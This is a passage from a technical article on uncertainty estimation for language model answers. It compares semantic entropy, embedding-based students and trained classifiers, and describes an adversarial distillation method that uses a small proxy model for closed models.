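For separate meanings, the integral becomes the chance that two random answers match. That chance is 0.46 for the first Skagen model, so its score would be 0.78. Phillips and colleagues chose this entropy because they can calculate it exactly for the type of distribution the student predicts.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of exam questions, used here without the answer options.

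| Method | Samples per new question | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled embeddings | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Student trained on those embeddings | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Classifier trained to predict semantic entropy | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Classifier trained on right and wrong answers | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |

The student needed no new samples and did about as well as the embedding spread it learned from. The spread was a weak target on TriviaQA, where semantic entropy did much better. A classifier that learned from labelled answers beat the student on both sets, and on MMLU it scored slightly above semantic entropy from 32 samples.

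All three trained methods use the large model's internal states, so they don't work on a closed model without changes. A user could replace those states with an open model's embedding of the question, but that would contain less information about what the closed model has learned. The 128,000 training samples would also cost about $8,000 at $0.0624 each, as much as drawing ten samples for each of 12,800 questions. The user may have to pay again when the provider releases a new model version.

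A student that predicts dispersion perfectly gives a low score to every error that the large model always repeats. An imperfect student might give some of these errors a higher score because it has learned that the model's answers to similar questions tend to vary. This would be useful, but the student isn't trained to do it. The classifier trained on right and wrong answers can learn to recognise repeated errors if people have labelled enough of them.

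#### Training a small model to imitate the closed model

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for closed models. It samples several answers to each training question from the closed model and keeps those that agree best with one another. A small open model, the proxy, learns to reproduce these answers. Meanwhile, another network learns to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and the proxy is penalised in training when that network succeeds.

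For a new question, the user needs only one answer from the closed model. The proxy processes the question and that answer, and the method reads its raw scores for the K most likely tokens at each position. It sets negative scores to zero and treats the results, αₖ, as amounts of evidence. One part of the uncertainty is the expected entropy from the Bayesian formula above, with token scores in place of counts. The other part is

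K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

This value is small when the proxy has strong evidence for at least one token. With K = 3, it is 0.1 if the scores sum to 27 and 0.5 if they sum to 3. The method multiplies the two parts and averages the product over the least reliable tokens in the answer.

Cui and colleagues report an AUROC 18.2% higher on average than the best competing method for closed models. They also report that a proxy 1% of the closed model's size is enough.

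Training the proxy on only the most consistent answers can make it more certain than the closed model. If the closed model's ten answers to the Skagen question split 6-3-1 and the method keeps the five most consistent, all five will be 1890. The proxy then learns only 1890, although four of the ten answers were different. It also learns any wrong answer that the closed model always gives to a training question.

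The proxy may do better on new questions. It learned from different text before the imitation training, so it may have little evidence for an answer that the closed model repeats confidently. It can then flag an error that no number of samples from the closed model would reveal. But a small model has also learned fewer facts. It may have little evidence for a correct answer about an obscure railway, and the user would get a false warning.
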